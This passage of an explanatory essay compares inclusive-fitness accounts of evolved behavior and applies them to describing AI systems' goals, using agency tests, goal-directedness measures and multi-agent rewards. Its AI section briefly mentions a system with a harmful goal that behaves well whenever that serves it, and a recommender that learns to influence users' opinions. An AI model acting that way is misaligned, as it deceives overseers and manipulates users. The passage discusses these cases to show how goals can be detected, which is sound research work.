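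### Mutations that rarely change behavior

The result also depends on which mutations can arise. So far, an organism has either always helped or never helped. Suppose instead that nobody helps and a mutation makes its carriers help with probability *δ*. A carrier loses 3*δ* by helping and gains 2*δ* on average from its partner, which has the mutation half of the time. Both help with probability *δ*²/2, which adds 2*δ*² through synergy. The carrier's lead is

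−*δ* + 2*δ*²

A mutant that always helps has a lead of 1 and spreads, while one that helps one time in a hundred has a lead of about −0.01 and dies out. Any mutant that helps less than half the time also dies out, because it seldom helps on the same occasion as its partners and so gets little of the synergy.

More generally, if everyone helps with probability *q*, selection favors small increases in helping when −1 + 6*q* is positive and small decreases when it is negative. Helping therefore disappears if it starts below 1/6 and increases until everyone always helps if it starts above 1/6. The weighted-sum payoff has the same equilibria, with stable ones at never helping and always helping and an unstable one at 1/6. *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping* (2014) derives the same payoff from a general model of helping in groups. For pairs, adding a share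 of the partner's payoff to the player's own gives the states that a population approaches in small steps. For the alarm callers, too, the weighted-sum payoff has its equilibrium at the level that small mutations lead to, which is calling one time in three.

Levin and Grafen defend inclusive fitness on similar grounds. They object that neither of Okasha and Martens's payoffs is Hamilton's inclusive fitness. The weighted sum includes the partner's whole payoff instead of only the part the actor causes, and the Grafen 1979 payoff is neighbor-modulated fitness. Their own version compares the player's behavior *x* with what its partner and the rest of the population normally do, *y*:

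*V*(*x*, *y*) + *r*[*V*(*y*, *x*) − *V*(*y*, *y*)]

This definition is more faithful, but it doesn't change the results of the test, because it differs from the weighted sum only by *rV*(*y*, *y*), which the player's choice doesn't affect. In the helping game it again gives −1 for helping a non-helper and 0 for not helping.

The assumption about mutations makes the difference. Levin and Grafen assume that if two behaviors are possible, so is every random mixture of them, and they examine mutants that only occasionally depart from normal behavior. They prove, for a two-player game and for a model of many small groups, that such mutants fail exactly when individuals maximize inclusive fitness.

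They explain this by separating two effects of relatedness. Relatedness determines how much weight an actor gives its partner's offspring, and it also makes the partner more likely to behave as the actor does. When a behavior is rare, the actor and its partner hardly ever both show it, so only the first effect matters.

Levin and Grafen expect most behavior to be like this because behavior depends on circumstances, but they say part of the argument is intuition that still needs proof. In the helping game, allowing mixtures doesn't rule out a mutant that always helps, and that mutant still spreads through a population of non-helpers. Whether inclusive fitness is the right goal for this population therefore depends on whether such a mutation ever occurs.

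### An agent that asks what would happen if others did the same

The economists Alger and Weibull (2013) arrived at the Grafen 1979 payoff in *Homo Moralis* by asking which preferences would evolve in people who choose their own behavior. In such models, individuals inherit preferences instead of fixed behavior. Their preferences determine their choices, and the resulting payoffs determine how many descendants they have.

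Alger and Weibull found that a mixture of selfishness and morality is stable when nobody can observe anyone else's preferences. They call a purely selfish agent *homo oeconomicus*. At the other extreme is *homo kantiensis*, named after Immanuel Kant, which does whatever would give the best payoff if everyone did likewise. *Homo moralis* lies between them and maximizes

(1 − *κ*)*V*(*x*, *y*) + *κV*(*x*, *x*)

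where *κ* is its degree of morality. The stable value of *κ* depends on how strongly similar individuals tend to meet. If *κ* equals *r*, this is the Grafen 1979 payoff.

In the helping game, with a partner that doesn't help, *homo oeconomicus* compares −3 for helping with 0 for not helping and refuses. *Homo kantiensis* compares 5 with 0 and helps. For *homo moralis*, helping is worth 8*κ* − 3, so it helps if *κ* is above 3/8. Helpers can likewise invade a population of non-helpers only if relatedness is above 3/8.

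What an organism would have to maximize depends on whether its preferences are secret. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) gives an example in which unrelated individuals harvest a shared resource, such as fish in a lake. An individual's fitness is (10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*², where *x* is its own effort and *y* is its partner's. If both partners maximize their own fitness, each chooses an effort of 4 and has a fitness of 16.

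A spiteful mutant would want to lower its partner's fitness as well as raise its own. If the partner can detect this, it expects the mutant to harvest heavily and reduces its own effort to about 3.87, while the mutant increases its effort to about 4.52. The mutant's fitness is then about 16.02, so spite spreads. If the partner had kept its effort at 4, the mutant would have lowered its own fitness by choosing any effort other than 4. The goal that evolution favors therefore depends both on relatedness and on whether others can detect the goal and respond to it.

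Another objection concerns the main result itself. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample and a way to repair the result, but also shows that the result fails if the players can settle on randomized choices. Any stable preference then produces the same behavior as that of a regular altruist, an agent that cares about its partner's payoff as well as its own. The weighted-sum payoff describes this kind of goal.

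Even where the Grafen 1979 payoff predicts behavior correctly, the sort of agent it describes is unclear. The term *rV*(*x*, *x*) could mean that the player can make its partner act the same way, that it expects its partner to do so, or that it cares about what would happen if its partner did.

Causal control is the least plausible of these, since relatives act alike because they share genes. Expectation fits an agent that cares only about its own offspring and treats its choice as evidence of what its relatives will do. Alger and Weibull's agent doesn't have to believe that its choice reveals or affects anything, because it has a moral preference for acts that would work well if others did the same.

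The formula is consistent with either an expectation or a preference, but the two would lead to different behavior in an agent that knew what its partner had done. A selfish agent that learned its partner hadn't helped would have nothing left to infer, and would refuse to help because it would lose 3 offspring by helping. An agent with the moral preference would still value helping at 1 and would help. In the evolutionary model, each organism has a type and never learns its partner's choice, so selection gives no reason to prefer either description.

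### Circumstances that no individual controls

These games take relatedness as given, but in a real population it depends partly on behavior, such as how far offspring move from home. *When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?* (Lehmann and Rousset, 2020) examines what an organism could maximize in a population of many small groups connected by limited dispersal, whose members belong to different classes, such as queens, workers and males.

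They look at uninvadable states, in which every possible mutant eventually dies out. The normal trait is then the best response to itself, since no mutant gene can multiply faster in that population. They say something is maximized only in this sense, and don't claim that average fitness rises as the population evolves.

The recipient-centered measure is the average reproduction of a mutant gene's carriers. It predicts the gene's success, but it is a poor goal for some classes of individuals to maximize. In the example of a termite-like insect, a sterile worker scores zero whatever it does, while a male has a positive score even though his trait affects nobody's reproduction.

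Lehmann and Rousset's actor-centered measure is inclusive fitness calculated separately for each class. Suppose normal workers raise a colony's output from 1 to 1.5, and a mutant worker raises it to 1.56. The mutant's inclusive fitness is then 4 percent (0.06/1.5) of the combined reproductive value of a gene copy in a queen and one in a male. They prove that each class's trait maximizes this measure at an uninvadable state, regardless of how strong selection is or how the effects interact.

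But this inclusive fitness is that of the average carrier of a gene in that class. A gene's success depends on how often its carriers are in each class and how many other carriers live around them, and both result from what earlier generations did. A gene that makes its carriers stay home, for example, leaves later carriers with more relatives nearby, as low dispersal did in the crowded-patch model. An animal that stays home can't change how related it is to its present neighbors, because that depends on whether its ancestors stayed.

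Lehmann and Rousset can still write down a payoff for a single individual under strong selection, but they have to treat the individual as if it controlled these circumstances. They reject this as a description of an agent.

Weak selection removes the difficulty. A mutation with small effects barely changes relatedness or the proportions of the classes. To a first approximation, these depend only on how the rest of the population behaves, so an individual can take them as fixed. Lehmann and Rousset prove that at an uninvadable state each individual appears to maximize its own inclusive fitness, provided the others do too. A biologist could assign this inclusive fitness to an animal without knowing its genes.

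Selection can be weak because mutations change behavior only slightly or because the behavior has little effect on fitness. In the helping game, if mutations change the probability of helping only slightly, a population of non-helpers stays as it is. If instead all payoffs are divided by 100, a mutant that always helps still has a fitness advantage of 0.01 and spreads.

The game's basic cost and benefit would wrongly give −0.01 in the second case. Lehmann and Rousset avoid this error by using regression to average the effects over the partners that carriers of a gene would meet. In the original units, a rare helper's average effect is −1.67 on itself and 5.33 on its partner. Subtracting 1.67 from half of 5.33 gives the correct lead of 1. The individual can have its own inclusive fitness, but calculating it requires knowing how often carriers of a gene meet one another.

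The proof also assumes groups of constant size, though Lehmann and Rousset expect similar results when group size fluctuates, and it excludes animals that recognize kin by genetic cues. It describes a population already in an uninvadable state and doesn't show that a population will reach that state.

Lehmann and Rousset point out that *rb* − *c* should be close to zero near an uninvadable state, since selection has already used up the possible improvements. A 2014 review by Bourke found only a weak tendency for *rb* − *c* to be positive in field tests of Hamilton's rule, but on their account this doesn't necessarily count against the theory. They recommend measuring *rb* on its own to find out how much relatedness matters. Their reading of the review is reasonable, though *rb* − *c* could also be near zero because the behavior has little effect.

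### The denial that individuals have an inclusive fitness

Critics of the theory draw a stronger conclusion from interacting effects. In *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013) deny that any one quantity is maximized in every case. Allen and Nowak (2016), in *There is no inclusive fitness at the level of the individual*, argue that an individual's inclusive fitness doesn't exist for most evolutionary processes, because it is a sum of separate effects and effects usually interact. They also say that natural selection doesn't generally lead organisms to maximize it, and that six recent publications by supporters and outside observers agree with them on both points.

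*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) gives the mathematical reason. In a general game between neighbors, the formula for an individual's fitness contains products of different individuals' behavior, and one can't divide a product into a contribution from each. In the helping game, the product is 4*yz*, the synergy that appears only when both partners help. The formula has no such products in a game where each helper loses a fixed amount of fitness and provides a fixed benefit. Every individual then has an inclusive fitness effect, and in that model it equals the effect calculated from the recipient's side.

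Lehmann and Rousset agree with much of this, including that inclusive fitness under strong selection isn't a property of a distinct individual. They disagree with Allen and Nowak about maximization partly because they define costs and benefits as averages over a gene's carriers. These averages exist even when effects interact, so a gene's average carrier can have an inclusive fitness, and selection can maximize it at an uninvadable state. The sum that Allen and Nowak describe still doesn't exist for any one animal.

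The remaining disagreement is over weak selection. Allen and Nowak's denial concerns evolution in general, so a proof for weak selection doesn't refute it. Biologists can still be justified in treating animals as maximizing their inclusive fitness if the approximation is good for the traits they study. Lehmann and Rousset compare it to Newtonian mechanics, an approximation accurate enough to land people on the moon, and cite successful predictions about sex ratios and conflicts within families. The comparison is fair for traits that evolved in small steps, but biologists seldom know the size of the mutations that produced a social behavior, whereas engineers know when Newton's equations are accurate enough.

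Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on van Veelen's general version of Hamilton's rule, describes an emerging theory of nonlinear cooperation. Such a theory could predict which social behaviors spread, without assigning a goal to any organism. A biologist who still wants to describe the organism as an agent has to specify which mutations are possible. For the non-helpers in the helping game, inclusive fitness based on the game's basic cost and benefit is the right goal if mutations change the probability of helping only slightly, but not if a single mutation can produce an animal that always helps.

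## Choosing descriptions of AI systems

People also describe AI systems as agents with goals. Training resembles natural selection in that it keeps behavior that scores well and discards behavior that doesn't. Inferring a system's goal from its training therefore raises the same problem as choosing between the two fitness measures. Two proposed goals can predict the same training outcome, although the system's own actions control only one of them. As with organisms, control means that the favored behavior raises the quantity even if everyone else's behavior stays the same.

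### Two copies of one policy

A policy is the rule that determines what an AI system does in each situation, and reward is the score that training is meant to increase. As an invented example, suppose two copies of one policy interact, and each helps the other with probability *p*. Helping lowers the helper's reward by 1 unit and raises the other copy's by 4.

A developer could train the policy in two ways. One is to generate many policies, pair each with a copy of itself and keep the policy with the highest score. Each copy's expected reward is then −*p* + 4*p* = 3*p*. The slope is *b* − *c* = +3, so this procedure ends with a policy that always helps.

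The other way is to update each copy's actions using only that copy's own reward. The procedure makes an action more likely if it tends to precede a higher reward. The copies act independently in each round, so a copy that happens to help is no more likely to receive help in that round. Helping therefore lowers its reward by 1 on average, so the slope is −1. The procedure ends with a policy that never helps, and both copies get 0, although each would get 3 if they always helped.

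We can describe the policy that the first procedure produces as each copy maximizing its own reward, or as each copy maximizing the pair's total reward. Both descriptions correctly predict that training will favor helping, because the copies are alike and each one's expected reward is half of the total. The two descriptions make different predictions when someone changes only one copy.

| First copy | Second copy | First copy's reward | Second copy's reward | Pair's reward |
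|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Helps | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Doesn't help | Helps | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Doesn't help | Doesn't help | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the first copy stops helping, its own reward rises from 3 to 4, so helping wasn't maximizing its own reward. The pair's reward falls from 6 to 3, so the second description still fits. Under the policy that never helps, a single copy that started to help would lower its own reward from 0 to −1 and raise the pair's from 0 to 3, so only "each copy maximizes its own reward" fits.

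A copy's own reward corresponds to neighbor-modulated fitness because it includes help from the other copy. The pair's reward corresponds to inclusive fitness with a relatedness of 1, if inclusive fitness is defined as the weighted sum that includes the partner's whole payoff.

### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues propose a causal test of agency. A system is an agent if, given the chance to adapt, it would behave differently when its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if its customers responded differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails the test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

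The main example is a mouse on ice that can try to go left or right. It ends up where it intended three times out of four and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. Trying to go right therefore gets the cheese 70 percent of the time, and trying to go left gets it 30 percent. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, the mouse starts trying to go left.

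The test can also separate what an agent seeks for its own sake from what it seeks as a means. The mouse adapts to changes in how slippery the ice is because its position matters to it, but only as a means of getting the cheese. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice.

Kenton and colleagues don't discuss inclusive fitness, so applying their test to the two copies is an inference. Suppose a developer reduces the benefit of help from 4 to 0.5 and repeats the training. If training selects whole policies, the slope changes from +3 to −0.5 and the new policy doesn't help. If training updates each copy by its own reward, the slope is −1 at either benefit and the policy never helps. Only the first procedure adapts the policy to how much helping benefits the other copy.

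The developer had to repeat the training because a policy that is just one fixed probability can't respond to anything. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy according to reward. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, since the policy no longer changes. Similarly, a thermostat would keep switching on a heater that someone had rewired to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

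Their algorithm for finding agents assumes that separate agents have separate goals. When they apply it to a human and a robot with the same goal, it wrongly assigns all the decisions to one agent. It would presumably also treat two copies that maximize the pair's reward as one agent, but this is less clearly a mistake, since one policy determines what both copies do.

The algorithm also fails when an agent's decision affects its own goal only through other agents' responses. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's payoff, while the first agent's payoff depends on what the second does. The algorithm doesn't recognize the first agent's choice as a decision. The help a copy receives has the same structure, because it depends on the other copy's action. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would learn to influence their own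 payoffs indirectly, by adopting a decision rule that others respond to.

The way an AI system is described can affect judgments about its safety. One proposal for content recommendation was to reward a system for the clicks predicted by a user model instead of for actual clicks. An earlier analysis had concluded that such a system would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build the user model from past data. If people began to respond differently to recommendations, the data would change, which would change the predicted clicks and then the policy. On this reading, the system does adapt to how its recommendations influence people. The original diagram of the system was ambiguous because it left out where the user model came from.

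### Prediction as the only standard

One can reject the demand for control and hold that a description of a system's goal only has to be useful for prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a view of this kind. He called treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires the "intentional stance", and held that it is appropriate when it helps predict what the thing does. On this view, "each copy maximizes its own reward" is a good description for anyone who only wants to know how training will turn out.

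Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation that compares two kinds of explanation for a system's behavior. A "device" explanation lists which output follows each input, while an "agent" explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. An observer starts by giving the two kinds equal odds, watches the system, and then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each.

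The test case was a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four colored balloons. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the device explanation fit better. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was favored by about 940 to 1. The agent explanation was also favored when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because simple reactions would have been unlikely to get the triangle there.

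The result depends on which explanations the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The calculation gives each explanation a penalty, which is lower the better the explanation predicts the path. The device explanation had a penalty of about 64, and the explanation using agents with one fixed goal had 92, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the agent explanation's penalty fell to 30 and the triangle looked like an agent. They accept this dependence and therefore call their definition of agency relative.

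Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. The approach uses only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent. It also has little basis for identifying an agent when a system has very few possible behaviors, because a description of the goal can't be shorter than a description of the behavior itself. A policy that always helps its copy is one example.

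MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, still use prediction as the standard, but within a causal model. Given a candidate goal, they find the most random behavior that achieves each possible level of success, from worst to best. They pick the one that best predicts the system's behavior, and the score is how much better it predicts than random guessing. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

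MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for any goal the system's decisions can't affect. This is close to the condition that an organism must control its maximand, although they don't draw the parallel. So a copy can't be goal-directed toward the help it receives from the other copy if the other's behavior doesn't depend on its own.

The measure can also compare the two descriptions of the copies. In its basic form, it gives a high score to the worst possible behavior for a goal, because that behavior is as predictable from the goal as the best behavior. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative in these cases. With that adjustment, a policy that always helps has the following scores.

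| What counts as the decision | Goal: own reward | Goal: pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| One choice that sets both copies' behavior | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| One copy's choice, with the other's fixed | −0.69 | 0.69 |

Both goals, maximizing a copy's own reward and maximizing the pair's, fit the behavior perfectly when the decision is which policy both copies will follow, as it is in training. When only one copy's action is being decided, the same behavior is the best possible for the pair's reward but the worst possible for the copy's own.

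Someone who cares only about prediction can accept this table. A developer who wants to predict the result of training can use either goal. A developer who will later modify a single copy, or pair it with a different system, needs a description that also predicts the effects of that change, and only the pair's reward is a candidate. The disagreement between the two views is therefore smaller than it first appears, and is mostly about which situations a description has to cover. On the causal view, it has to cover interventions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating their score under interventions may help to separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

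The modeler still has to choose the variables. MacDermott and colleagues note that every policy without randomness looks perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. They also criticize Kenton's algorithm because it can find an agent in one diagram of a system but not in another of the same system, depending on which variables the modeler labels as mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues had acknowledged that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables a model includes.

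*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott's definition, and argues that researchers who try to locate goals inside a system have trouble defining what counts as a goal. It recommends studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations of many interacting agents, drawing on biological work about goal-directed organisms. The example of the two copies supports part of this argument, because the scores in the table depend on what the modeler treats as a decision. But once the modeler chooses to ask about one copy, the signs of the scores no longer depend on the modeler's judgment.

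### Goals in language models

Kenton's definition has spread to work on systems built from language models. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of it called "functional agency" and notes that people who work on AI use much looser conditions for agency than people who study human behavior.

The causal test is also easier to run on language models in one respect. Kenton and colleagues say it is easy to inform a human that an action now has different effects, because one can explain it in words. The same should be true of a language model, which can respond to a written description without further training. For instance, a researcher could tell one copy that its partner has been replaced by a simple program that never helps. A copy that maximized the pair's reward would still help. A copy would stop if it maximized only its own reward and had helped because it treated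 its choice as evidence of what the other copy would do. This experiment is a suggestion based on Kenton and colleagues' definition, and a model's answer might reflect what it had read about cooperation more than any goal.

Published evaluations of language models have instead measured how strongly a model pursues a goal that someone gives it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates this from ability. A model might fail at a task because it lacks a necessary skill or because it has the skill and doesn't use it, and only the second shows a lack of goal-directedness. The evaluation gives models tasks that combine several capabilities and accounts for how capable each model is. It covered models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that most weren't fully goal-directed. Developers have since replaced those models with much more capable ones,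 so the finding may not describe current systems.

Distinguishing ability from use is helpful, but it doesn't identify a goal that nobody assigned, and behavior alone may not either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with a harmful goal could behave well whenever good behavior served that goal. Its method therefore has two parts. The first tests an agent's ability, changes its environment in controlled ways and gives it tasks with several goals, to see whether its goal-directed behavior carries over. The second examines the agent's internal representations for information about its beliefs and plans.

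Biologists have no close equivalent of the second part, since their claims about an organism's goal concern only its behavior. Researchers can look inside an AI system for a representation of a goal, but finding information about the goal there wouldn't by itself show that the information controls what the system does.

### Inclusive fitness as a reward

None of these works on agency uses inclusive fitness, but researchers have built it into training. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) give each artificial agent a "genotype", a short string of numbers. The similarity *h* between two agents is the fraction of positions at which their strings match. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff multiplied by the *h* between them.

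In one experiment, 64 agents with different six-position genotypes played prisoner's dilemmas against one another. Each agent could recognize its opponents but couldn't see their genotypes, and learned separately how to treat each one. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents for which *hb* was greater than *c*, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When the agents received only their own payoffs, they all defected.

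This confirms the biology less strongly than it may seem to. The agents learned independently, so each could treat its opponent's behavior as fixed. Cooperating then changed an agent's reward by exactly *hb* − *c*, so an agent that learned to increase its reward had to follow Hamilton's rule. The experiment shows that the learning worked and that rewards of this kind can produce degrees of cooperation between full teamwork and full rivalry.

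In a second experiment, agents couldn't tell their opponents apart. There were eight communities of eight agents, each community had its own three-position genotype, and agents had nine partners on average. Cooperation was more common when benefits were high and when most partners came from the agent's own community, because similar partners lower the benefit that cooperation requires. By a rough calculation, if partners come evenly from the whole population, their average similarity to an agent is about 0.49, so the benefit must be about twice the cost. If a link to another community is only a tenth as likely as one within the community, average similarity is about 0.75, and a benefit of 1.3 times the cost is enough.

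Rosseau and colleagues add each partner's whole payoff to an agent's reward and don't subtract the help the agent receives. This makes no difference in their games, where the agents learn independently. It would matter if developers used the same reward while selecting whole policies, because the procedure could then count relatedness twice, once in the reward and once in the pairing. Suppose a policy meets its own copy half of the time and a stranger with fixed behavior otherwise. The reward gives half weight to the partner's payoff, and helping costs 2.5 and gives 4. More helping changes the policy's own payoff by −2.5 + 2 = −0.5 and its partner's by 4 − 1.25 = 2.75. Half of 2.75 is about 1.38, so the total is positive and training favors helping, although Hamilton's rule opposes it.

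Rosseau and colleagues hope that such rewards will lead to increasingly complex social strategies in richer environments, where agents gather food, fight and reproduce. For example, they suggest that an agent might learn to mediate between two others if it shares 60 percent of its genotype with each of them and they share only 20 percent with each other. So far this is a proposal, and their results come from simple games.

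### Where training differs from selection

In training, the counterpart to relatedness depends on the setup. In the example of the two copies, selecting whole policies acts like a relatedness of 1 and updating each copy by its own reward acts like a relatedness of 0, though the policy and the payoffs are the same. A developer could choose a value in between. If a policy meets its own copy a fraction *q* of the time and a partner with fixed behavior otherwise, the slope is −1 + 4*q*, and training favors helping only when *q* is above 1/4. The developer can change *q* partway through training, and can do so without noticing by altering how the system selects partners.

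Relatedness in nature also varies, but common ancestry keeps it roughly uniform across an organism's genes, so those genes tend to favor the same goal. Nothing guarantees such agreement between the parts of an AI system. Kenton and colleagues analyze a common design in which an actor chooses actions on the advice of a critic. The actor's goal is a high rating from the critic, and the critic's goal is to predict the actual reward accurately. Their method identifies two agents with different goals, but it also allows a coarser description of the system as one agent that pursues reward.

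A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward, when the actor and critic together clearly are. The comparison with genes is an inference, but it suggests that a developer should check whether the parts of a system share a goal before saying that the system has one.

A high score in training shows that a system's behavior produced reward in the situations it met, but not that the system represents the reward or would pursue it elsewhere. For example, MacDermott and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a goal region in a small grid with a cliff. They widened the region from one square to three and calculated the best policy each time. The policy's goal-directedness toward the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8. When they instead searched for the goal that best predicted the behavior, the score stayed near 34. The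 policy always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a goal that included only those squares described it better than the reward did.

They also prove that if a system's decisions affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, the system looks at least as goal-directed toward that step as toward the outcome. A policy trained to increase reward may therefore look just as much as if it pursues whatever normally leads to reward. Kenton's test could distinguish these two goals by breaking the link between reward and what normally leads to it, as with the mouse's position and the cheese, if the system can adapt.

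The example of the two copies leaves the same uncertainty. Selecting whole policies favors any policy whose copies help each other, and several policies meet that condition. One helps every partner, another helps only partners it recognizes as copies, and a third helps new partners and any partner that has helped before. All three earn 3 per round in training. If paired with a stranger that never helps, the first would keep helping, the second would never start, and the third would help once and then stop.
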